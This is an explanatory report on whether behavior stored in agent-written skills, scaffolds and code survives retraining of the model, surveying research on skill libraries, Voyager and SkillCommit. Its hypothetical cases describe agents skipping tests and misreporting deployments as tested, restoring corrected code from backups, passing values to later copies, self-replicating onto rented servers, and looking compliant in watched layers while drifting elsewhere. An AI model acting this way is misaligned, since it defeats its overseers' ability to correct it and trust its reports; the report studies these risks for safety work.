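# Agent-written skills, scaffolds and code, and whether their behavior survives retraining of the model

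## What an agent keeps outside its model

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. It makes plans, runs commands, creates files and adjusts to the results. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists much the same traits and distinguishes the agent from the AI model, the trained program that powers it. In most current agents, the model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text.

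Many agents now also write files for their own later use, including scripts, notes, instructions and even changes to the program that runs them. These files remain after a task ends, and after a developer retrains the model to stop an unwanted behavior.

### Weights, scaffold and session

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model, unless someone trains it again.

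A language model alone cannot run a command or save a file. Developers make it an agent by surrounding it with code, prompts and rules, which together are called a scaffold or, in many papers, a harness. In *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, the scaffold consists of a fixed text placed before every call to the model, the code that turns the model's requests into real actions, and the code that extracts a final answer. A scaffold usually works in a loop. It sends the model a task, the model replies with a request such as "run this program", the scaffold runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model gets another turn. The scaffold also controls what enters the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) includes this role in its definition of a harness.

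A session is one continuous stretch of such work, and the agent loses its context when the session ends. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Unless someone retrains the model, anything the agent needs in later sessions has to be stored outside the context, in files.

Files alone can change an agent's behavior a good deal. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave agents a long series of grid puzzles that repeated the same kinds of puzzle with new inputs. Each puzzle started a new conversation and the weights stayed frozen, so only written material carried over. Agents lost points for wrong answers and for requesting worked examples. When an agent built on GLM-5.3 Flash was told to write, check and save one program for each kind of puzzle, it lost 74% fewer points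 on new instances of familiar puzzles than the same agent with its files wiped before every puzzle. Both had the same weights, so the improvement came from the files. On kinds of puzzle it had not seen before, the agent showed no measurable improvement.

A stored artifact is anything an agent writes that outlasts the session and can affect later behavior. Many stored artifacts are skills, which are procedures saved as code or written instructions that an agent can load for a later task. A skill library is the set of skills an agent keeps, together with the means of finding the relevant one. Voyager, an agent from 2023, kept its skills as program code. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), the same function is a tool when someone outside supplies it ready-made and a skill when the agent proposes it, revises it from experience and maintains it. Skill files have become common. *Skillware*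 (Fan and Lan, 2026) used a collection of 138,133 distinct ones, though people as well as agents write them.

### Retraining, model swaps and corrigibility

Retraining means further training that changes a model's weights, here usually to remove an unwanted behavior. A model swap replaces the agent's model but keeps its files, history and surrounding code.

Developers turn to retraining first for partly historical reasons. Early language models kept nothing after answering a question, so their mistakes came from the weights or the current prompt. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe a period when improving a system largely meant modifying or replacing the model, and when later training on examples and human preferences taught models to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Retraining also scales well, because one corrected set of weights serves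 every user. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that this later training is often the dominant safety mechanism in systems that are not agents, and that plain text instructions do not usually override deeply trained safety habits. For an agent that persists and rewrites parts of itself, however, Tallam regards the trained disposition as only an "initial condition".

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that current safety frameworks test models inside good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training events, so a scaffold rewritten between two assessments goes unexamined. They worry about systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while its weights stay frozen. They present this concern as a hypothesis and propose an experiment, which they did not run.

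Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, including changes to its goals, code or operation, without resisting or undoing it. A fully corrigible agent may still keep misbehaving after a correction if the correction didn't change the part of the system where the behavior was stored.

### Four kinds of stored artifact

How far retraining can reach into a stored artifact depends on the part the model plays when the artifact takes effect.

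- **Standalone code** runs with no model involved. Examples are a job that the operating system starts every night, or a hook, a piece of code that fires whenever a certain event occurs.
- **Callable code** runs when the model asks for it. The model chooses the moment and the inputs, and the code fixes what happens next.
- **Written instructions** act only through the model, which reads them and decides what to do.
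- **Scaffold code** surrounds the model. It sets what the model sees, which actions are open to it, and what becomes of its replies.

Code does the same thing whichever model calls it, as long as the software it needs is still installed. Written instructions have no such fixed effect because, as Fan and Lan point out, what they mean in practice depends on the task, the model, the rest of the context, the available tools and the permissions in force. An instruction also has to reach the model to work. In one of the *Continual-ARC* runs without special guidance, GLM-5.3 Flash had stored a written rule for every kind of puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time, chosen before the next puzzle was known. The relevant rule reached the model on 40 of 154 occasions.

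Agents are moving some of their stored behavior from prose into code. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), two agents played 25 video-game-like puzzles. When they could also write skills and tools, operations on their notes fell by 17% with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 24% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The paper attributes the drop to the agents putting the same knowledge into executable form, which they could apply without rereading and reinterpreting it. If that pattern holds in ordinary work, more of what an agent has learned will be stored in code, where the model's judgment has less influence over it.

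Skills can also be small add-ons to the model's weights, and Li's survey includes these. They change only through training, so they count as part of the weights here.

### One habit in four places

Suppose a company uses an agent to deploy its software. The test suite takes forty minutes and often fails for reasons unrelated to the latest change. Over several weeks, the agent finds that deployments finish sooner when it skips the tests, and it saves that practice. The model's developer notices and retrains the model on thousands of deployment tasks, until it runs the tests every time when it starts with no saved files. Whether the company's agent still skips the tests after the retraining depends on where it saved the practice.

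The agent once wrote a script that copies the newest code to the live servers without testing it, and scheduled the script to run at two every morning. Retraining the model doesn't affect this deployment, because the operating system runs the script without calling a model. The retrained model could repair the script, but only if a later task led it to open the file and it noticed the missing test step. Until then, the job will keep running unchanged unless someone edits or cancels it by hand.

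Suppose the agent saved a callable function named "deploy", which builds the software and uploads it without running any tests. The retrained model still calls this function because it is the obvious way to deploy. If the model first runs the test suite as a separate command, the software gets tested even though the function is unchanged. But if the function's description reads "checks and deploys the current version", the model may reasonably assume that the function runs the tests, call it, and report that it deployed a tested version when no tests ran. The model still has its new disposition to test before deploying, but it acted on a false belief about its own earlier code.

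An agent may have stored the old behavior in a written instruction, such as a deployment skill file that reads "build, upload, restart; skip the tests, they are slow and their failures mean nothing." If the model is then retrained to run tests, the file conflicts with the new habit, and the model has also been trained to follow instructions in its context. Either influence could prevail, and much depends on whether the developer's training tasks included files like this one. If the skill folder was empty during retraining, the model learned to run tests when nothing told it otherwise, which is different from learning to run them against advice. Retraining has its best chance of working directly on written instructions, because they affect behavior only through the model's weights.

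Skipping tests can persist in the scaffold's own loop after the model is retrained to run them. If the agent had edited the loop so that a successful build leads straight to the upload, the retrained model never gets a turn in which to run the tests. In a milder version, the model gets a turn, but the test command isn't on the list of permitted actions, so the request returns an error. If a developer asked, the model would answer that it always runs the tests before deploying, which correctly describes its disposition but not what the scaffold lets it do.

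These cases can all occur without the agent resisting its developer. The scheduled job has no disposition at all. The retrained agent would be resisting if, for example, it noticed that its developer had removed the shortcut and then restored the shortcut from a backup.

### Behavior as a function of weights and artifacts

The example has a compact general form. Let W stand for the model's weights, A for the stored artifacts and x for the task and its circumstances. The agent's behavior B is then a function of all three:

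B = f(W, A, x)

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues similarly represent a self-improving system as a pair, frozen weights and a changeable scaffold. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define an agent's policy by its model and context together. The policy gives the probability of each next action, and the available tools determine which actions exist. They also note that model editing, which makes precise changes to a model's knowledge, cannot modify an agent's memory or tools.

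For a single call to the model, the function breaks down into three steps:

B = act_A( model_W( prompt_A(x) ) )

The scaffold and the stored instructions first turn the task into a prompt. The model then turns the prompt into a reply. Finally, the scaffold and any callable code turn the reply into an action. Only the second step uses the model's weights, W. Standalone code skips that step, so changing W cannot alter its result.

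Retraining replaces W with new weights W′ and leaves A alone. The developer then checks the behavior, typically with clean files A₀. A good result shows that f(W′, A₀, x) is acceptable, but the agent at work produces f(W′, A, x). The two agree only if the accumulated files make no difference to the behavior in question or if the retraining taught the model to cope with them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, and consider how much a better workshop can add to the same hands. The comparison also applies to new hands in an old workshop. If the guide on the saw is set two centimeters short, a craftsman with newly trained hands will still cut short boards until somebody moves the guide.

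Drawing conclusions about an agent from its model alone is therefore risky. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that doing so rests on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, but acknowledges that its own evidence against the assumption is preliminary. Few experiments separate the model's influence from the harness's. *SkillBuffBench* notes that most existing comparisons either test each model in its maker's harness or vary the model inside a single harness, so a difference in results may come from the model, the harness or the interaction of the two.

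Tallam ran a small test of restoring one of an agent's inputs while leaving another changed. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini and had a file describing it as careful. Tallam rewrote the file to make the agent quick and decisive, let it build up memories in that role, and then restored the careful description but kept the memories. A second model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 before any change, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the old description was restored, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The test used five tasks and one model family, and it changed text while the weights stayed the same. It therefore supports the general logic of the formula but doesn't directly test the effect of retraining.

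A change of weights can also alter what an unchanged file does, because it changes what Tallam calls "the interpreter of the instruction". A safety rule that the old model followed may lose its force under the new one, and so may a bad habit. The scaffold can also hold outdated fixes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so engineers added context resets to the harness. The resets were still there when the harness was used with Claude Opus 4.5. People wrote that fix, but one written by an agent would also have stayed in place.

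The model's weights and the agent's files affect each other over time. A retrained model keeps writing files, and may correct the old ones or copy their mistakes into new ones. If the developer later trains on records of the agent's work, habits from the files can pass into the weights.

In this notation, a model swap replaces W with V, the weights of another model that nobody trained against the habit. Most of the available experiments are swaps. They can show whether a stored behavior survives a change of weights, but a successful transfer to V does not establish that the behavior would survive in W′, after training aimed at removing it. The question is how much of an unwanted behavior remains in the skills, scaffolds and code an agent has already written after developers retrain its model to remove that behavior, and what else they must change to remove it.

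## Three views on whether retraining is enough

Writers on AI safety disagree about how far retraining a model can correct an agent that keeps its own files. Some argue that retraining doesn't change the files the agent has stored. Others argue that the model still decides how to act on what it reads, so good training protects against bad files. A third group thinks the files are easier to correct than the model's weights, because people can read and delete them, and worries more about what an agent may learn in its weights.

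Few of these writers discuss retraining by itself. Most discuss continual learning. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates while it is in use. The updates can go into its weights, context window, memory, scaffold or tools, so the term covers stored artifacts as well as training during use. The three views are partly compatible, since someone can believe both that retraining leaves an agent's files untouched and that the files are easy to fix.

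### Retraining doesn't reach what the agent has stored

Developers usually make a model capable first, then train it to behave well, test it, and release it with its weights frozen. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues call the benefit of this order the "last-mover advantage" of safety interventions, since nothing changes the model after safety training. Safety training loses this advantage if the agent keeps learning after release, because the agent's own updates come later than the developer's.

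Much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, assumes that the model doesn't change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference keynote, says that many existing techniques assume "a single static base model". Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the same concern about alignment research that assumes frozen weights. An agent that only writes files keeps its weights frozen, but its behavior can still change.

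Retraining doesn't fully restore the developer's final say over the agent's behavior, even though it comes after the files the agent has already written. Those files take effect again each time the agent works, some of them after the model has replied. The agent also starts writing again when it returns to work, so the developer's change is the latest only until the agent saves something new.

Subramani and colleagues expect several safeguards to weaken as a result. Developers can use automated tools such as Petri to run a model through thousands of test scenarios before release. The results become less informative once the deployed agent has accumulated months of memory. An auditor could fill a test agent's memory with the same amount of invented material, but Alex Mallen, whose argument they cite, thinks it is much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that form in real use.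 The software company's agent, for instance, skips tests because of a particular run of false alarms, so an invented memory would have to reproduce both the alarms and the conclusion the agent drew from them.

Data filtering has a similar weakness. Some developers remove dangerous material from the text a model first trains on. An agent that can look up information, work out what it implies and save the result could rebuild part of what the filter removed.

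These changes can happen without an attacker. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and goes into use. Over six months of legitimate discussions with security researchers about software vulnerabilities, it learns more about how to exploit them, although nobody intended this. In the example the model itself changes, but an agent could store the same lessons in a skill file.

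Seth Herd, who co-wrote the LessWrong sequence, had earlier reached a similar conclusion by considering what makes a worker useful. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions in an office but never gets better at the job. He expects agents that learn to have a large economic advantage, because almost every task has details that written instructions miss, such as which folder certain reports belong in.

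The same memory can hold beliefs that change how the agent applies its values. Suppose a developer has trained an agent to be helpful, honest and harmless toward people. If the agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion, it will apply its values very differently. Herd describes this as a change in the agent's functional alignment. The agent's weights have not changed, and it would still describe its values in the same words.

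A developer wants the agent to learn useful things and nothing that shifts its alignment. Herd doubts that anyone can separate the two neatly. He grants that most learning only helps an agent pursue the goals it already has. But people remember a conclusion because it changes how they will act, and he expects the same of AI systems, so a filter can't simply reject memories that affect behavior. The software company's agent would save "skip the tests" for the same reason it saves the server's address, perhaps in the same file.

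Tallam adds an account of why some changes are harder to govern than others. *Layered Mutability* divides a persistent agent into five layers, and gives each layer ℓ a score for how much trouble it causes the people overseeing it:

g_ℓ = μ_ℓ · c_ℓ · (1 − r_ℓ) / (o_ℓ + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behavior, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. Each runs from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, keeps the score finite when a layer is almost impossible to observe.

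| Layer | Rate of change (μ) | Effect on later behavior (c) | Reversibility (r) | Observability (o) | Score (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training on large amounts of data | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training for good behavior | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| The agent's written description of itself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
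| Changes to weights during use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam offers these values as illustrations of the method, not as measurements. In this example, a developer could control training well and still face most of the difficulty outside it. Retraining for good behavior acts on a layer that scores 0.08 and leaves the memory, which scores 0.61, unchanged. The table has no row for skills or scaffolds written as program code, so it covers only part of what agents store.

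The layers also affect one another. An agent's description of itself influences what it notices, which influences what it saves, which may influence the data for later training. Tallam calls the result a ratchet, because undoing the first change works less well once its effects have spread. The small experiment with a restored self-description showed the same pattern. Delay is therefore a risk, and overseers should set their schedule by the deepest layer that is changing. By this standard, a developer that retrains its model every few months is slow if the agent edits its memory every day.

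An agent's files may also end up running on a model that the developer doesn't control. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, Egg Syntax (2026) considers agents built on OpenClaw, an open source scaffold that sends requests to a language model. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one such agent from another, and anyone can download the rest. An agent can copy itself by uploading those files to a server and starting OpenClaw there. In one harmless example, a user tells her agent to make a copy, and it rents a server and sets up the copy while she sleeps. Even with a history and a to-do list, the files might come to one megabyte, compared with about a terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters.

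A company that provides models could try to stop them from running such agents. Egg Syntax expects this to work only partially, because the agents can switch to any model and provider. Retraining would have the same limit, since a developer can correct its own model but the agent's files can run on another company's model. When the post appeared in March 2026, Egg Syntax thought only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent running for long, but expected more models to become capable of it, including open source ones. Egg Syntax describes a possible threat, similar to computer viruses, and considers it much less severe than a model copying its own weights.

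### What an agent's own writing means for corrigibility

If an agent chooses what to write, accepting a correction requires it to let the developer change its weights, and not to save the old behavior beforehand or restore it afterwards.

Some agents load a description of themselves into every session. Tallam compares this file to a constitution because editing it changes how the agent behaves, whereas people often resolve to change and stay much the same. An agent that can edit the file can "choose the self that later acts", so developers can't assume that the agent they approved is still the one running.

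Retraining can affect how the new model treats the files that the old model saved, including whether it follows, repairs or restores them, but it doesn't change what the old model already chose to save. A model with good dispositions may therefore start work in a folder that a model with worse dispositions prepared.

Some agents might preserve a behavior deliberately. As Subramani and colleagues report, Mallen argues that an AI system whose values favor long-term influence has a motive to pass those values on to later instances of itself. Such values would then spread more readily than others. An agent could pass them on directly through shared files, and several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already work from one instruction file.

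An agent can restore a behavior without such a motive. Suppose the software company's staff delete the "deploy" function that skips the tests, and the model's developer retrains the model. The next deployment calls the function and fails. The agent looks for the missing file, finds it in a backup and puts it back, as a conscientious engineer might. It has undone a correction without knowing there was one. Being corrigible would help the agent only if it had a note explaining why the function was deleted.

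An agent may also disagree with a correction openly. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants its models to hold. In a passage that Subramani and colleagues quote, Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the constitution after real reflection. Reporting a disagreement leaves the decision with the developer, whereas writing the objection into the next session's instructions puts it into effect before anyone has agreed to it.

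### The model still decides

On one view, retraining is still the main remedy even though files outlast it, because a written instruction does nothing until a model reads it. A well-trained model can refuse an old instruction, interpret it narrowly, or rewrite the file that contains it. It also reads the instruction while working on a particular task, whereas a person who reviews the file in advance has to guess which tasks the agent will use it for.

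Herd accepts much of this, despite his worries about memory. A commenter who agreed with him predicted that most current alignment efforts would fail with future systems. Herd replied that learning agents "still have an LLM at their heart, so aligning that LLM is still important", and that existing methods of training and testing remain relevant. He still thinks these methods leave a gap.

Tallam observes that plain text rarely overrides deeply trained safety habits, which also lends some support to the view that retraining is enough. Where training affects behavior more than the files do, a developer who retrains the model is changing the stronger influence. But which influence is stronger can change, and Tallam expects the order to become less stable once agents can alter their own weights.

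A more ambitious view relies on character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values instead of separate rules for separate requests. Subramani and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" that character training will improve until it is hard to dramatically override a model's character, even with a good deal of further training. A model that kept its character through changes to its weights would probably also keep it while reading a skill file, which doesn't change the weights. They also find it plausible that a model's later reflection would never dramatically override good motivations that had been deeply instilled.

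Anthropic seems to share this hope. In its constitution, it aims for a "reflective equilibrium", in which Claude has examined its core values and endorses them. Subramani and colleagues infer that Anthropic expects values to be more robust and carry over better to new situations after substantial reflection. A model with such values might recognize a bad instruction in its own files even if it had seen nothing similar in training.

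Subramani and colleagues expect agents to examine their highest goals, for example when two of their goals conflict, but acknowledge that several other researchers disagree. If those researchers are right, agents will revise their methods and leave their values alone. That would help prevent the kind of change Herd describes, in which an agent reinterprets its values. It would do less to prevent the skipped tests, because skipping tests is a method.

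For agents that update their weights during use, Subramani and colleagues suggest a small amount of character training every day before the model returns to work. A developer could adapt this to stored files by including the agent's current files in the training tasks. The model would then practice running the tests with the old advice in its context, under conditions closer to those it will face at work.

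The case for relying on the model is weaker when a file contains false information. In the deployment skill file, the false claim is that the test failures mean nothing, and it appears to come from the agent's own experience. A model with excellent values, including a concern for reliable software, might believe it. To avoid the mistake, the model would need to doubt its own notes and check them, and training in good character doesn't necessarily teach that habit. The model also can't control code that runs without it.

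Models differ in how they treat stored text. In *When Memories Get Good*, HunterJay, another LessWrong contributor, reports informally that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, always brought up an irrelevant note, while Claude ignored it. HunterJay expects newer models to use their memories more successfully. That could help or hinder efforts to correct an agent, because a model that judges relevance well may ignore a bad stored instruction, but it may also judge the instruction relevant and follow it more reliably.

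### Files are easier to correct than weights

An agent that learns has to keep what it learns somewhere. If the software company's agent stores its habit in a skill file, the staff can search the folder for the word "test", see when the instruction appeared, and delete it. If the agent instead acquired the habit through training on its own work, there would be no line to delete, and its developer could only observe the behavior, train against it, and observe again. People who favor stored files for this reason claim that they are easier for developers to correct than hidden changes to the weights, not that retraining corrects them.

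In the post *Continual Learning in Token Space*, the software vendor Letta writes that when an agent keeps what it learns as text, developers can read it, save and compare versions of it, return to an earlier version, or delete it. Letta has a commercial interest in agents of this kind, but programmers have long done the same things with ordinary code.

Subramani and colleagues, who argue that safety training is losing its last-mover advantage, also prefer that agents learn through text. They think all the risks they describe are much more severe when an agent's updates are unbounded and inscrutable. An unbounded update can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, and readers can't tell what an inscrutable update changed. Their main example is weight updates, although they allow that people may learn to interpret some of them. If an agent learns through text,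 developers can remove its memories when its behavior drifts too far. They can also filter what the agent retained, which is more precise than filtering everything it saw. A monitor can read the memory alongside the agent's reasoning and actions.

Tallam's illustrative scores fit this preference, since the agent's written description of itself has the lowest score and changes to weights during use have the highest. The low score depends on someone reading the file. If nobody does and its observability falls from 1.00 to 0.05, its score rises from 0.02 to about 0.25, which is higher than the score for either kind of training. Even reading may not be enough, because a reviewer can see what is in an agent's memory without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions.

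Inspection can also shift problems to the layers that overseers watch less closely. Tallam warns that an agent under pressure to perform may come to look good in the closely watched layers while its behavior changes elsewhere. For example, if a company reviewed only an agent's notes, it might find nothing wrong in them even though the agent's script had become unsafe.

Text is easy to delete partly because it is small and separate from the model, which also makes it easy to copy. Subramani and colleagues concede that learning through text may be more dangerous in this way than learning through weights, and cite Egg Syntax's scenario. They are still more worried about memories that people can't read and that many agents share.

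The advantage also depends on agents continuing to learn through text. The introduction to the sequence warns that agents limited to text updates "might be outcompeted". The third post quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that no AI system could invent one new field of knowledge after another purely in its context window, because language models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material unlike anything in their training. Subramani and colleagues think that text updates may be enough for most white-collar jobs but that the hardest research may need weight updates. They hope that companies won't release agents with unbounded updates to the public, but expect open source versions to appear once continual learning is widespread. Companies may then feel pressure to follow if those agents are much more capable.

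### Factual questions that divide the views

The problem grows as more of an agent's behavior moves into artifacts. If agents store mostly facts, such as server addresses and file locations, retraining the model will still correct most of what matters. If they store whole procedures and rewrite the code they run on, a developer who changes only the weights will correct a shrinking share of the agent's behavior.

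It also matters whether unsafe behavior gets into the files without anyone intending it. Developers can guard against deliberate tampering by controlling who may write to a skill library, but this helps less if the agent's ordinary work introduces the behavior, because the agent needs write access. Subramani and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary work could do this, and compare it to how people rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time.

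Another question is whether artifacts written under one model work under another. Letta counts this portability among the benefits of learning in text, while Egg Syntax treats it as a danger. If skills often fail under a new model, changing the model would disable many bad files along with the good ones.

A file may still work after the model is retrained but no longer have its harmful effect. For example, the retrained model might keep using the "deploy" function but run the tests first. Experiments therefore need to measure whether the unsafe habit persists after retraining, separately from whether the agent can still use the file.

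Finally, the argument that files are the easier part to correct assumes that deleting them removes the unwanted behavior for good. Someone has to find every copy, including those in backups and in other skills the agent built from the original, and the agent must not produce the behavior again. At the software company, the tests would still take forty minutes and often fail for no good reason, so a retrained model with an empty skill folder would have the same incentive to skip them as the old one.

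## How agents write and reuse skills

How much of an agent's behavior ends up in its files depends on how it makes skills and which ones it keeps. Most systems follow a similar cycle. An agent attempts a task, gets feedback such as an error message or a failed test, and tries again. Once a check confirms that a procedure works, the agent saves it as a skill, with an index entry for finding it later. On a new task, it retrieves the skills that seem relevant and uses them alone or as parts of a larger procedure. If a skill fails or goes out of date, the agent may revise it, merge it with another, or delete it.

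Li treats this cycle as a form of learning. The agent's work updates its skill library, which then influences what the agent does next. The rule for updating the library is a learning rule, and the check that admits or rejects a skill determines which skills the agent learns. Two agents with identical weights can therefore acquire different habits if they check their skills differently. Most research on such libraries is recent. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, 2 date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

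### Voyager's loop

One of the two systems from 2023 set the pattern for much of what followed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built an agent that plays Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players gather materials and craft tools that let them gather better materials. Voyager sent text requests to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. It worked in a loop:

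1. GPT-4 proposes the next task. It sees the character's inventory, health and surroundings, along with the tasks that Voyager has completed or failed, and its instructions ask for varied discoveries that are not yet too hard. Wang and colleagues call this step the automatic curriculum.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt includes relevant skills from the library and asks for a function that later programs can reuse.
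3. Voyager runs the program and collects messages from the game and any errors in the code.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 compares the character's state with the task and judges whether the program succeeded. If it failed, this instance suggests a correction, and the first one rewrites the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
5. If the program succeeded, Voyager saves it. The smaller model GPT-3.5 writes a description, which another model converts into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The embedding becomes the index entry.
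6. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, converts the result into an embedding, and retrieves the five skills with the closest descriptions.

Crafting a stone shovel is one of the skills that went through this loop. GPT-4's first program tried to craft the shovel without enough materials. The game's feedback showed that the character needed two more sticks, and two more planks to make them. GPT-4 then added code that counts the sticks. If there are too few, the code counts the planks, cuts an acacia log if necessary, and makes what is missing. After the second instance of GPT-4 confirmed success, Voyager saved the function.

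Suppose the curriculum later proposes making an iron shovel. The description is similar to the stone shovel's, so the search would probably return the stone shovel function, and its code would appear in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 could call the function or copy its method of checking for materials into a new program. Voyager builds its more complex skills from simpler ones in this way, so a mistake in the old function could spread to new ones.

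Without the check in step 4, Voyager discovered 73% fewer distinct items. But the check made mistakes, such as failing to recognize that a piece of spider string meant the character had beaten a spider.

### Voyager without its library

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with the agents ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which they had adapted to Minecraft. Voyager found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. It made wooden tools after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, and was the only agent to make a diamond tool, in one of three runs. The other agents lacked several of Voyager's parts, so this comparison can't show how much the skill library contributed.

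A second test better isolates the library's effect. Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, placed it in a new world, and gave the agents four tasks they had not done before. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed, with the number of successful runs out of three in parentheses.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
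| Voyager with its library | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT alone | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without its library, so most of the competence these tasks required was in GPT-4 and the surrounding loop, which could work out the procedures again. With the library, it needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds. Some of the competence was in the library's files, since AutoGPT, which also ran on GPT-4, went from no successes to 4 out of 12 when it received them. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

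Voyager's success without its library supports the concern that an agent could rebuild an unwanted skill after someone deletes it, though the exact numbers are uncertain because each task had only three runs.

### Folders built around a SKILL.md file

Voyager stored each skill as a single program, but the common form in 2026 is a folder that combines written instructions with code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced this format in October, and Anthropic published it as an open standard in December. According to Willison (2025), the standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters, and OpenAI's Codex joined them within days. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, including duplicates across sources. Its previous count, in January 2026, found 37,000.

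In this format, the deployment skill of the software company described earlier might look like this:

```
deploy/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/release.sh
    references/servers.md
```

A skill requires only a SKILL.md file, which begins with the skill's name and a short description, then gives instructions in ordinary language. Optional folders can hold programs for the agent to run and documents for it to consult.

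An agent loads a skill in stages to save space in its context window, an approach that Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* calls progressive disclosure. At first, the agent sees only each skill's name and description. If a skill seems relevant, the agent reads its full instructions, then opens its other files as needed. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, stresses that the agent's choice of skill depends on the description, so a good procedure with a vague description may never run.

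Voyager's search program selected which skills were given to GPT-4, but with SKILL.md folders the model usually selects them itself. Retraining the model could therefore change which skills an agent opens.

Agents have difficulty choosing the right skills from a large library. In *SkillsBench*, agents had only the few skills supplied with each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the same tasks more realistic by letting agents decide which skills to load and then adding distracting skills from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even though the right skills were still available.

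Agents can also maintain these folders. In *SkillFlow* (2026), an agent updates its library with a patch that summarizes the lesson and lists which files to add or change and which obsolete ones to delete. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every skill a file of notes on how it has worked in practice, and can merge overlapping skills and remove those that keep failing or go unused. A new skill that includes tests must pass them before the system registers it, but a skill made only of written instructions gets weaker checks. By contrast, Hermes Agent edits its skills without a test by default, according to *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026).

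### SkillCommit's replay test

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter method, which accepts a change to the skill library only after repeating earlier work with that change. It is designed for a common problem. When an agent combines several lessons into one general skill, it may drop a condition that one of the lessons needed. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the library in three stages.

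In the first stage, when the agent fails a task, a "teacher" writes a short correction. The teacher can be the same model with a different prompt, but it also sees the right answer. He and Yang call the correction a patch, and discard any patch that gives the answer away. The agent then retries the task with the patch but not the answer. If it fails again, the teacher revises the patch, up to three attempts in all. The teacher wrote a working patch for about 88% of failed tasks.

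One example comes from a set of questions about basketball salary rules. A team signs two players in the same year and uses a special exception for the first because it doesn't have enough room under the salary cap. The agent judged the signings separately and called both legal. But using that exception rules out several others for the rest of the year. The patch tells the agent to update the team's salary and remaining exceptions after each signing, and it worked on the first attempt.

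The second stage tests whether the patch belongs with an existing skill. SkillCommit finds up to four skills with similar wording and tries each one on the new task. It also tries the patch on tasks that the skill already covers. For a skill p, a patch q, the new task x and n earlier tasks x_1 to x_n, the compatibility score is

C(p, q) = [ρ(p, x) + ρ(q, x_1) + … + ρ(q, x_n)] / (1 + n)

where ρ is 1 if the agent solves the task with that skill or patch and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the old skill solves the new task, and the patch solves two of the three earlier ones. The score is then (1 + 2) / 4, or 0.75. If it reaches a set threshold, a model also judges whether the skill and the patch correct the same kind of mistake. If no existing skill fits, SkillCommit looks for other unused patches that could form a new skill with this one.

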